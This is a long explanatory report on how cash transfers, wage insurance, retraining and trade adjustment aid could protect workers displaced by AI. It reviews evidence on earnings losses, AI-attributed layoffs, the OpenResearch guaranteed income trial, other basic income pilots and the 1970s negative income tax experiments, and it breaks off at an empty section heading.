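# Cash transfers, wage insurance and adjustment aid as protection against AI job loss

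## Job displacement and the forms of support for it

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs the work, as when a plant closes or a company drops a department. It excludes quits and dismissals for misconduct. Governments have tried to help displaced workers, and people on low incomes more generally, with regular cash, insurance against unemployment or lower pay, retraining, and special aid for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Researchers have tested most of these, but nearly always in labor markets where most other people kept their jobs. Advanced AI might displace workers faster than past shocks did, and in more occupations at once. That has not happened so far, and it is unclear which findings would still hold if it did.

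### What a displaced worker loses

According to *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), US employers lay off about 7 percent of their workers in an average quarter, or about 9 million at 2011 employment levels. Many of these layoffs, perhaps most, cost the worker little money and do little lasting harm, so economists who study displacement look at a narrower group. Davis and von Wachter count a man as displaced only if he had at least three years with his employer, and only if that employer had 50 or more staff, shrank by 30 to 99 percent over two years and did not then recover. These rules screen out most quits and temporary layoffs, but they also select the workers with the most to lose, which matters for interpreting the numbers below.

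A displaced worker goes without pay between jobs, and the next job often pays less, sometimes permanently. The worker also loses what the job provided besides money, such as a routine, standing in the community and a reason to stay in the labor force. These nonmonetary losses are the hardest to measure. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the earnings histories of Pennsylvania men to national death records from 1980 to 2006 and found evidence of higher death rates among the displaced. Other research has linked displacement to earlier retirement, less stable employment and lower educational achievement among the workers' children. Lost income or health insurance surely contributes to these outcomes, so the nonmonetary losses are probably only part of the cause.

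### The size of the earnings losses

The classic estimate also comes from Pennsylvania. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, used quarterly earnings records for 5 percent of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. They compared people who stayed with one employer throughout with people who had at least six years at a firm and left it in the 1980s as it shrank by 30 percent or more. The gap between the two groups' pay had been fairly constant for years before the layoffs, so the economists treated any widening as the effect of losing the job. Five years after losing their jobs, the displaced workers still had losses averaging about 25 percent of their 1979 earnings.

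The average worker who left their job in the last quarter of 1981 had earned $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars.

| Year | Actual pay | Pay without the job loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | $20,258 | $22,396 | $2,138 |
| 1982 | $15,669 | $21,944 | $6,275 |
| 1983–85 | | | about $17,200 (interpolated) |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $24,962 | $5,203 |
| 1987–91 | | | about $26,000 (projected) |

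Jacobson and colleagues measured the losses for 1981, 1982 and 1986. The figure for 1983–85 comes from a straight line between 1982 and 1986, and the last row assumes that the 1986 loss continued. On those assumptions, the worker lost about $54,700 over the ten years after the layoff, or two and a half years of the old pay. If the gap had instead closed steadily to nothing by 1991, the loss would have been about $39,100, or 1.8 years of the old pay. Either way, 1982, when time out of work presumably reduced earnings most, accounts for less than a sixth of the total. By 1986 the worker was earning only about $2,100 a year less than the old pay, and the rest of that year's loss was missed raises.

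Workers with this much seniority made up only about 18 percent of displaced workers nationally, and people with shorter tenure probably lose less. But the estimates may understate the losses of senior workers, because Jacobson and colleagues excluded the roughly one-quarter of leavers who had no further recorded earnings in the state. They could not tell which of these workers were jobless and which had moved away. Including them with zero earnings would have made the estimated losses about 15 percentage points larger. Workers who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession had smaller losses, but five years later they still earned 16 percent less than a stably employed comparison group. Nearly all of their first-year loss came from hours not worked.

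*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson and colleagues, offers a few explanations for why pay might stay low after a displaced worker finds a new job: the worker's skills may have suited the old firm especially well, the old firm may have paid above the going rate, or the worker may have accepted low pay early on in return for higher pay later. These explanations have different implications for policy, since retraining might replace a lost skill but cannot restore a wage premium that came from a union contract. The article reports that even people who found work in the same industry had major losses, and that age and sex made only a slight difference, while local labor-market conditions mattered more.

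Davis and von Wachter used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to measure how earnings losses after displacement vary with the unemployment rate. Men lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if they were displaced when unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Both figures cover the 20 years after the job loss and discount later losses at 5 percent a year, so they are not directly comparable with the undiscounted totals above. The doubling is the closest this literature comes to evidence on what happens when many people lose their jobs together.

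### Forms of support

Unemployment insurance temporarily replaces some of the lost income of people who have lost a job and are looking for another. It generally does not compensate them for lower pay once they are working again, which accounted for most of the loss in the Pennsylvania example.

Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. The payment doesn't cover the raises they would have had in the old job. For the average worker in the table, a payment of half the wage difference in 1986 would have covered about a fifth of that year's true loss, and few schemes would still have been paying by then.

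Retraining is also meant to address lower pay in the next job, by raising what the worker can earn. It depends on employers hiring in an occupation that the worker can learn in a reasonable time.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme created in 1962, supported workers who lost jobs to foreign trade until it lapsed in 2022. It combined income support with training, and so covered both the time out of work and the lower pay afterwards. But workers qualified only if officials had traced their job loss to trade, and a similar programme for AI would need a way to establish that AI caused a job loss.

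Guaranteed income is regular cash paid to a selected group with no conditions on work or spending. Universal basic income (UBI) is the same kind of payment made to every member of a society. Both cover some of the income lost while a person is out of work, and some of the later loss if their new job pays less, because the payments continue after they return to work. The amount doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a program that pays $1,000 a month pays the same to someone who lost a $25,000-a-year job as to someone who lost a $125,000-a-year job.

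None of these forms of support directly replaces work, but wage insurance and retraining may get people into new jobs. Cash can at best soften the effects of lost income.

### How support changes the incentive to work

Critics of cash support worry that it will lead people to work less, and economists separate two reasons why it might. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, earning $800.

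Suppose a worker earns $800 for a 40-hour week at $20 an hour. A guaranteed income of $200 a week brings the total to $1,000. An extra hour still pays $20, but the worker can now afford to work less and might cut back to 38 hours. This is the income effect, the change in how much people work because they have more money, when the pay for an extra hour stays the same.

Now suppose the government instead offers $600 a week and takes back 50 cents for every dollar earned. At 40 hours the worker loses $400 of the benefit and keeps $200, so the total is again $1,000. But an extra hour now adds only $10. If the worker cuts back to 34 hours under this scheme, the further drop of four hours is the substitution effect: the change in how much people work because an extra hour pays more or less after taxes and lost benefits. (The hours are invented. How large the responses really are is an empirical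 matter.)

The forms of support differ mainly in their substitution effects. Unemployment insurance has a strong one, since taking a job ends the payment. Wage insurance instead encourages people to take work by making a poorly paid job worth more, although it also reduces the reward for holding out for a better one. Unconditional cash has only an income effect on recipients, at least until taxes rise to pay for it, so trials such as the OpenResearch study of monthly payments are especially informative about the income effect.

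### What the main research designs can show

People who sign up for a programme usually differ from people who don't, so researchers learn little about its effect by comparing the two groups. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the programme or to a comparison group by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the programme. The weak point is attrition, the share of participants whose later outcomes were never recorded. If people who are doing badly stop answering surveys more often in one group than in the other, the comparison is biased.

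Governments rarely assign permanent benefits by lottery, but researchers can use eligibility cutoffs to estimate a programme's effects. A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cutoff, who are otherwise alike. If displaced workers qualify for wage insurance at age 50, a jump in re-employment between those laid off at 49 and those laid off at 50 is good evidence that the insurance caused it, provided nothing else changes at that age. The result applies to people near 50 and may not hold for a 30-year-old. It is also harder to interpret when take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit, is low. If only one in ten eligible workers claims the payment, even a large effect on those who claim will look small across everyone eligible.

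Both designs usually leave the surrounding economy unchanged. A trial with a thousand recipients doesn't change local wages, rents or the number of people applying for each job, but a national programme or a large wave of displacement might. Economists call these general-equilibrium effects, and comparing individuals in the same labor market mostly cannot detect them.

### AI-attributed job loss as of December 2026

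The most widely quoted numbers on AI and layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71 percent from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of these to AI. That brought the AI total since January to 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to Challenger figures in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The AI total was 160 percent higher than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts of all kinds fell 41 percent.

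The AI count varies widely from month to month. It was 38,579 in May, roughly 1,300 in October and 16 times that in November, which suggests that a few large announcements drive it. The companies citing AI are changing too. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that in November consumer-products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

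The wider labor market shows no wave of job loss, though it is not strong. Unemployment fell from 4.1 percent in October to 4 percent in November while employers shed 6,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The lower rate is less reassuring because the labor force also shrank by 178,000 that month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

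Employers' stated reasons for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Challenger tallies the explanations in company announcements but does not check them (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). A company may tell investors that it is automating when its real problem is falling sales, or it may automate without saying so. Some announcements also describe plans that stretch over years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) warns that the tally does not separate near-term layoffs from later ones. A count of layoffs also misses the jobs that employers never fill.

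Employment data avoid the problem of motives. Most studies that compare occupations more and less exposed to AI have found no clear relative decline in employment. How much displacement these results rule out depends on how small an effect the studies could have detected. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates this. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their work hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour per hour of use. Meng and Chen considered an extreme case, "full conversion", in which employers turned all of that saved time into lower employment. This would be a response of 0.36 per unit of AI time. In their re-estimate of one prominent comparison, the data rule out only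 responses above 0.39, so they can't rule out full conversion. For a second comparison, the numbers are 0.35 and 0.45.

The null results are compatible with employers having cut employment by every hour that AI saved, which at current levels of use would be one or two jobs in every hundred. The studies are evidence against a loss much larger than two or three in a hundred. But that conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

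AI's most plausible effect on employment so far is among young workers. Meng and Chen cite an August 2026 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of a 19 percent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Young workers in exposed jobs also had similar relative declines around the 2001 and 2008–2009 recessions. Other studies find that slower hiring contributes, which matters for the choice of support. A graduate who has never been hired has not been displaced, has no previous wage to insure and usually does not qualify for unemployment insurance, but would still receive unconditional cash.

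### Faster and broader displacement

People alarmed about AI and jobs argue that earlier technologies mostly improved over decades and hit particular sectors, whereas AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior workers in many fields (Tawil, 2026, *The AI Labor Debate*). One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades. Others expect AI to create more work than it removes, and can point out that 60 percent of US jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

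The argument bundles together two claims that are better kept apart.

Displacement is *faster* than in past shocks if a larger share of workers lose their jobs each year. For comparison, in Davis and von Wachter's series, the annual displacement rate for men aged 50 or younger with at least three years at a larger firm rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5 percent in 1983, and the rates for 1980 to 1985 add up to more than 20 percent.

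Displacement is *broader* if it affects more occupations at once, so that the jobs a displaced worker would normally move into are disappearing too. The China trade shock, the surge of Chinese imports that put many US factory workers out of work, was narrow in this sense.

Job displacement can be fast or broad without being both. If AI took over most translation work within a year, displacement would be fast and narrow. Many translators would apply for benefits and training at once, but schools and hospitals would still be hiring. If most kinds of office work shrank by 1 percent a year for two decades, displacement would be broad and slow. Retirements would absorb much of it, but it would be hard to know which jobs to retrain people for. Speed mainly threatens support that has limited capacity or depends on unemployment being short. Breadth threatens support that depends on decent jobs being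 available elsewhere, including wage insurance, which pays nothing until the worker finds a new job.

Recessions are the main historical case of displacement that is both fast and fairly broad, but they are temporary. The 2.8 years of lost earnings that Davis and von Wachter found are therefore a poor forecast of losses from AI. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, displaced workers could lose considerably more, because there would be no recovery in which some of them could find better jobs.

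## How much less people work when they receive unconditional cash

In the best US trial of unconditional cash, recipients worked about 5 percent less, so critics have some basis for worrying that it reduces work. Smaller trials have reported results ranging from a large fall in employment to a large rise, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the cash.

### The OpenResearch study

The best trial comes from OpenResearch, a nonprofit research group that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. Two local nonprofits enrolled 3,000 people in and around Dallas and Chicago and paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month.

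Participants were 21 to 40 years old when they joined, and their 2019 household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty level. Household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent. About 58 percent of participants had a job at the start, 57 percent lived with children and 20 percent had a bachelor's degree.

The nonprofits left out households on disability benefits or in subsidised housing, because they could have lost that support if their income rose. Illinois also passed a law protecting most other benefits in the state. The trial therefore comes close to measuring how extra income alone affects work.

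Cash trials often lose track of their participants. In OpenResearch's trial, 97 percent answered the main survey after 18 months and 96 percent after 30, probably in part because the $50 gave the comparison group a reason to stay in touch. The researchers also had the payroll records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies, which don't depend on participants answering questions. They could match about 72 percent of the people who consented to these records.

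Older figures from the trial still circulate. In the 2024 opinion piece *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, Gerena quoted 1.3 fewer hours of work a week and a 2 percent lower likelihood of being employed. Vivalt and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, and most of the newer estimates are somewhat larger.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Effect of the larger payment |
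|---|---|---|
| Employed, from surveys | 74% | −2.2 points |
| Employed, from payroll records | 61% | −6.6 points |
| Employed, both sources combined | 63% | −3.9 points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.4 |
| Own income per year, without the transfer | $36,600 | −$1,800 |
| Household income per year, without the transfer | $48,200 | −$3,300 |

Vivalt and colleagues prefer the combined employment figure, a fall of 3.9 percentage points. They call it a fall in labor market participation, but it measures whether people had a job, so job seekers without work count as not participating. They estimate that hours fell by 1 to 2 a week, a range that reflects slightly different results from different surveys and time diaries.

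The gap between the survey estimate of 2.2 points and the payroll estimate of 6.6 points is large. Payroll records miss most self-employment and gig work, so a recipient who left a warehouse job to drive a taxi would look jobless in them. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because recipients did not report more gig or temporary work in the surveys. Recipients may also have overstated how much they worked. A companion paper found that they valued work more than the comparison group did and viewed people who don't work less favorably. If those attitudes affected their answers, the true fall is closer to the payroll figure. Even the combined estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anything from under 1 point to about 7.

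Most of the decline in hours seems to have come from people not working at all, rather than from workers cutting their hours. If a full-time job is 2,000 hours a year, 3.9 fewer workers per 100 people works out to 78 fewer hours a year per person, or 1.5 a week, which is about equal to the measured decline. Most recipients probably worked the same hours they would have worked without the cash. Low-paid jobs rarely let people choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of participants with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

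The gap between the groups widened over the three years, then began to narrow as the payments neared their end. After the payments stopped, the gap was smaller and could not be distinguished from chance.

### What the household keeps

Recipients got $950 a month more than the comparison group, or $11,400 a year. Excluding the transfers, their own income fell by about $1,800 a year, or 16 cents per extra dollar received. Household income excluding the transfers fell by about $3,300, or 29 cents per extra dollar, because partners and other adults at home also seem to have worked less. With the transfers included, household income rose by about $8,100 a year.

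The household figure is the less certain of the two. When participants estimated their total household income in a single number, their answers implied a fall of $4,200. Vivalt and colleagues scaled this down because they had checked the same kind of question about participants' own income against payroll records and itemised answers, and it seemed to exaggerate the fall. Without that adjustment, the household keeps about $7,200. Neither figure accounts for taxes, which would be low at these incomes.

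Whether 29 cents is a lot depends on what the cash is for. It is a substantial loss if a government wants to raise the incomes of working families. People who have just lost a job have no earnings to give up yet, so the loss for them depends on how much longer they take to find work and how much they work once they find it.

### Time, job quality and who cut back

Participants recorded their days in a phone app, in 15-minute intervals, on one random weekday and one random weekend day a month. Recipients worked about 12 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group. They spent most of that time on leisure, and a little on driving and other non-commuting travel. Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

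There was only weak evidence that recipients invested in education or business. Recipients in their twenties may have taken more college courses, but the difference was not statistically significant, and older recipients if anything took fewer. Recipients were more interested in starting a business and more willing to take financial risks. They did not start measurably more businesses, although the data are consistent with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points.

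Vivalt and colleagues found no clear evidence that cash lets people turn down bad jobs and wait for good ones, as its supporters argue. They tested this with 35 questions about pay, benefits, stability, hours and treatment at work. Recipients with jobs earned 11 cents an hour less than similar workers in the comparison group. That difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than 60 cents. On the combined index of job quality, the data rule out all but a tiny improvement, of at most 0.022 standard deviations. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but they seem to have sent fewer applications, and to much the same kinds of job.

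Before publishing, the researchers asked economists to predict the results. The 43 who answered the employment questions came fairly close on the fall in work, though they underestimated it. They also expected hourly pay to rise, but it did not.

Low-wage workers in their twenties and thirties may have had few better jobs to wait for. A displaced accountant or translator, whose skills are worth far more to some employers than to others, could gain more from a longer search. The trial provides little evidence about such people. The fall in work was concentrated among recipients without a bachelor's degree, and graduates' wages were, if anything, slightly higher with the cash. But the two groups together included only about 600 graduates, and the researchers treat all such subgroup results as exploratory.

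### Why thirty pilots disagree

The OpenResearch trial is one of many. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 US pilots that began between 2017 and 2025 and paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 assigned payments at random and published results on employment. In those 30, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, with individual results ranging from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

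The four pilots with at least 500 recipients look different.

| Pilot | Monthly payment | Months | Recipients | Comparison group | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $1,000 | 12 | 3,202 | 4,992 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $300–400 | 9 | 1,067 | 730 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 36 | 1,000 | 2,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | $450–500 | 24 | 695 | 1,402 | −5 points |

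The payments in Chelsea and Compton are given as ranges because published accounts differ. The average fall across the four is 3.2 points, and using OpenResearch's revised figure of 3.9 doesn't change it. Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, note that this fits the wider research on how people respond to extra income.

Chance explains most of the differences among the small pilots' results. The median pilot had 151 recipients and 175 people in its comparison group. If the cash had no effect and half the people in each group would have a job at the end, the difference between the groups' employment rates would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. The standard error rises to 7 points if 37 percent of people drop out, the average attrition in the 26 pilots where Corinth and Mayhew could determine it. If cash actually reduced employment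 by 3 points, about one such pilot in three would show a rise. The 30 actual results have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, not much more than chance alone would produce.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the difference in averages between the small and large pilots. The 26 smaller pilots average a rise of about 1.4 points, compared with −3.2 for the large ones. Random errors should largely cancel across that many pilots, and the gap is roughly a little over twice its standard error, so there is probably a systematic cause as well.

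Attrition is one possible explanation. In a hypothetical pilot, each group has 200 people, 100 of them employed, and the true effect of cash on employment is zero. In both groups, 74 people stop answering the survey. Half of the recipients who leave have jobs, so measured employment among those who remain is still 50 percent. In the comparison group, people with jobs are busier and have no payment to keep them interested, so 47 of the 74 who leave are workers. That group's measured employment falls to 53 out of 126, or 42 percent. Cash then appears to have raised employment by 8 points, but only because ten more workers dropped out of the comparison group than out of the recipient group. The bias could just as easily run the other way, and researchers who have only survey answers usually cannot tell.

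Some pilots also defined employment to include unpaid care at home. A mother who uses the cash to leave her job and look after her children still counts as employed in those pilots, so they can't detect the drop in paid work that critics worry about. Corinth and Mayhew recoded results where they could, but they couldn't separate out unpaid household work in Baltimore's pilot, which reported a 7-point rise in employment.

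Some of the difference may be real. The average pilot paid about $600 a month, well below OpenResearch's $1,000, and served households with incomes of about $19,000 a year. Corinth and Mayhew found slightly larger falls in employment where households started with more income, and Vivalt and colleagues saw the same pattern among their participants. But the effect did not grow with payment size relative to income, as it should have if payment size were the main reason.

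The rise of 0.8 points is therefore a poor summary, because it gives Kingston, New York, with 100 recipients, the same weight as Los Angeles, with 3,202. Weighting each pilot by its number of recipients changes the average to a fall of about 0.4 points. That figure isn't much better, because it depends heavily on Los Angeles, which lost 55 percent of its sample. The fall of 3.2 points is more believable, but mainly because it is close to the OpenResearch result. The other three large pilots add only modest support.

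### The California pilots, according to their supporters

Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income and Employment in California* (2026) argues that cash increases work. The organisation campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some early pilots, including Stockton's. It says that people with no spare money cannot skip a shift for an interview, fix a car or pay for a course, and that cash removes these obstacles. It also says that recipients in Stockton, Los Angeles and Oakland, which it calls the state's largest pilots, obtained full-time work "at up to double the rate of control groups".

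The selection of pilots does a lot of the work in that claim. Compton had 695 recipients, more than Oakland's 300 and Stockton's 131 put together, and the list leaves it out. Corinth and Mayhew have results for five California pilots:

| Pilot | Recipients | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Compton | 695 | −5 points |
| Oakland | 300 | +10 points |
| Alameda | 150 | −7 points |
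| Stockton | 131 | +7 points |

Employment rose by 0.2 points on a simple average but fell by 3 points when weighted by the number of recipients. These figures cover employment of any kind, so full-time work could in principle have risen while part-time work fell by more. Of the three pilots on the list, only Los Angeles is large enough to test this with much precision.

Kim, Castro and colleagues (2024) followed Los Angeles parents who lived below the poverty line and had been harmed by the pandemic, for *The American Guaranteed Income Studies*. They report in their summary that recipients were significantly more likely than the comparison group to secure full-time work rather than remain "unemployed not looking for work". But the same share of both groups, 18 percent, had full-time jobs at the final survey, six months after the payments ended. Recipients had started at 7 percent and the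 comparison group at 9 percent, so the share with full-time jobs rose about two points more among recipients.

The stronger-sounding claim comes from a type of regression that compares only two outcomes at a time. Suppose 18 in every 100 people work full time in both groups, while 6 in 100 recipients and 9 in 100 others are jobless and not looking for work (the 6 and 9 are invented). Recipients are then three times as likely to work full time as to be jobless and not looking, and the others only twice as likely, so the comparison favors recipients even though no more of them have full-time jobs. People can also leave the "not looking" category without finding work, by starting to look or by describing themselves as caregivers. In the same final survey, 18 percent of recipients were jobless and looking for work, against 10 percent of the comparison group.

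The brief's other evidence on jobs is weaker. It reports that 30 percent of participants in a San Francisco programme started a new job, but gives no figure for similar people who did not receive the cash, and many low-paid workers change jobs in any year. It also reports that 52 percent of Los Angeles recipients could cover a $400 emergency, but Kim and colleagues report about 15 percent.

Vivalt and colleagues asked directly about barriers to employment such as transport and childcare, and $1,000 a month made no significant difference to those barriers. The argument that cash helps people overcome obstacles to work is still reasonable, and it must be true for some people. A few of the Los Angeles recipients described buying a car to get to work or cutting their hours at one job to apply for another.

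Gerena, who runs a nonprofit that distributes cash, makes a better argument. He accepts that OpenResearch's recipients worked a little less, and argues that poor people deserve time for rest and for their children as much as anyone. The data can't show whether that time is worth 29 cents on the dollar. Vivalt and colleagues similarly note that recipients chose to spend part of the money on time away from work, which suggests that they value it highly.

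### The German trial

Supporters of basic income can also point to Germany, where a nonprofit called Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid 122 people 1,200 euros a month from June 2021 to May 2024. Almost 1,700 people took part in all, according to the Frankfurt School, one of the research partners. *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, by Bernard, Bohmann and colleagues, used administrative records and surveys and found no effect on whether people had a job or how often they moved into or out of one. A few more recipients than expected shifted to part-time work, which could be chance. If the shift was real, the government would lose revenue equal to about 7.5 percent of the transfer, or 90 euros a month per recipient. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education.

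The trial is too small to refute common assumptions about the harm basic income does, although WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), a statement from the university of one of the trial's leaders, presents the result as a refutation. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues analyse only 107 recipients in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*. If nine in ten participants had jobs, a simple comparison of a group that size with 1,500 others would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a fall as large as OpenResearch's 3.9 points.

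The participants also differed. Like those in the American trial, they were 21 to 40 years old, but they all lived alone and already earned at least 1,100 euros when they joined, according to a news report by KVIA. Most were therefore employed, and probably better paid than OpenResearch's participants, 42 percent of whom had no job at the start. Someone between low-paid jobs gives up less by waiting another month than someone with a steady job, who has a career to protect and knows that the payment will stop after three years. A German sample with almost no people between low-paid jobs would not show that response. DW reports that over two million people applied, so the participants may also have been unusually keen to see basic income succeed.

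The German sample has one advantage for studying AI displacement because it more closely resembles the people now in jobs that AI might take. Its results suggest that a modest payment would not lead many of them to quit. They are much weaker evidence of what the same people would do with the money after losing their jobs.

### Jobs for those who wanted them

In all of these trials, most people who wanted work could find it. In OpenResearch's surveys, employment in the comparison group rose from about 59 percent at the start to 74 percent during the trial, and average individual income rose from about $21,000 to $34,000. Recipients' employment and earnings also rose, but by less. In Los Angeles, the share of people working full time rose from less than 10 percent to 18 percent in both groups. Nearly all of the US pilots ran while the economy was recovering from the pandemic, and the German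 trial began during the same recovery.

Leaving a job is less risky when other jobs are easy to find. In the OpenResearch trial, work fell substantially more in Texas than in Illinois, and employment was growing much faster at the Texas site. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients there may have felt surer of finding another job. They treat this explanation cautiously because living costs and public benefits were also lower in Texas, and either could have had the same effect. Chelsea's pilot started within months of April 2020, when US unemployment peaked at 14.8 percent, and employment there did not fall. But its payments were small and lasted only nine months, so the weak labor market may not be the reason.

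If AI made jobs scarce, cash would probably reduce work by less than it did in these trials, because people who cannot find a job have no hours to cut and people who still have one would be more reluctant to give it up. The fear that recipients will stop working would then be a weaker objection to cash than it is today. Supporters hope that cash will help people into work, but this would also become less likely, because money for a car or a course helps someone get a job only if an employer is hiring. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by evaluators of the German trial, considers basic income alongside a job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it. Of the two, only the job guarantee would directly create jobs.

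## Payments that end and payments that last

Most cash trials in rich countries last three years or less, and participants know the end date when they join. People whose occupations disappear might need support for decades. Economists have reasons to expect a lasting payment to reduce work more than a short one, and other reasons to expect it to reduce work less.

### The case for each

Temporary payments add little to what a person will have over a lifetime. For example, someone might receive $1,000 a month for a limited time and spread the money evenly over 40 years, earning 3 percent interest on the unspent balance.

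| Length of the $1,000 payment | Equivalent monthly income for 40 years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | $42 |
| 3 years | $122 |
| 5 years | $198 |
| 12 years | $431 |
| 40 years | $1,000 |

By this calculation, a three-year pilot is worth about an eighth as much as a lifelong payment, so someone who plans over a lifetime should hardly change how much they work. Leaving a steady job is also risky if the payments will end, because the next job may be worse. People also need time to adjust. For these reasons, short pilots probably understate the effect of a permanent income.

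The opposite argument is that a short trial would overstate the effect of a permanent programme, because a short programme can amount to a "sale on leisure", as Burtless puts it in *The Work Response*, a survey of experiments from the 1970s. If a programme takes back half of every dollar earned, an hour off costs the worker only half as much as usual. Someone who wants to take a year off at some point therefore has a good reason to do it before the programme ends.

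Unconditional cash does not temporarily reduce the pay people lose by taking time off, so it has only an income effect. But people who cannot borrow may still concentrate their time off in the months when the money arrives, and the OpenResearch participants seem to have done something like this. Vivalt and colleagues report that participants used nearly all of the money each month to spend more or work less. Bartik and co-authors, who studied the same participants' finances, found almost no effect on net worth.

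A rough calculation also suggests that these participants were more likely treating the payment as ordinary income while it lasted than planning over their whole lives. Their extra $11,400 a year is worth about $1,400 a year if spread over 40 years, as in the table, yet their own yearly income fell by $1,800. If they had been planning over their whole lives, they would have given up about $1.30 for each extra dollar, far more than lottery winners give up. If they were treating the payment as ordinary income, making it permanent might not reduce work much further.

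### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the US government ran four experiments testing a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payment by a set share of the family's earnings. Burtless compiled the experiments' effects on hours worked.

| Experiment | Sample | Length | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1,357 | 3 years | −1% | −25% | |
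| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 809 | 3 years | −3% | −28% | |
| Gary, Indiana | 1,780 | 3 years | −7% | +5% | −30% |
| Seattle and Denver | 4,800 | mostly 3 or 5 years | −9% | −18% | −14% |

On average, husbands worked 7 percent fewer hours, and wives and single mothers worked 17 percent fewer. As in the OpenResearch trial, most of the reduction in hours came from people spending longer out of work rather than working shorter weeks.

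Seattle and Denver had the largest and most generous negative income tax experiment. A family of four with no other income received between $17,600 and $25,900 a year in 2013 dollars, and lost 50 to 80 cents of it for each dollar earned, according to Price and Song (2017) in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*. By Burtless's figures, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more than similar families in the comparison group and reported earning almost $1,800 less, which offset about two-thirds of the extra money. The offset was 29 percent for OpenResearch households, but the two figures aren't fairly comparable because the negative income tax also reduced what people gained from each extra hour of work (a substitution effect) and gave them a reason to hide earnings.

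Unreported earnings seriously weaken these results. When researchers checked participants' answers in Gary against employers' records, the fall in earnings disappeared. In Seattle and Denver, the fall in wives' earnings almost disappeared, although the results for husbands and single mothers mostly held up. People also dropped out of the experiments, and in New Jersey the group receiving payments shrank from 1,216 to 983, according to *The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024).

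Random assignment may have failed in some cities. Price and Song found that Seattle adults in the payment group had been earning about $1,400 a year less than the comparison group before the payments began, but they found no such imbalance in Denver. *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (2024) reports failed randomization in both Gary and Seattle. Whether a payment discourages work also depends partly on what it replaces. In Denver, and in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba, the same paper finds that single parents who had already been on welfare worked more under the negative income tax. Welfare benefits at the time could fall by nearly as much as a recipient earned, so the negative income tax probably let these parents keep more of what they earned.

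### Three years against five

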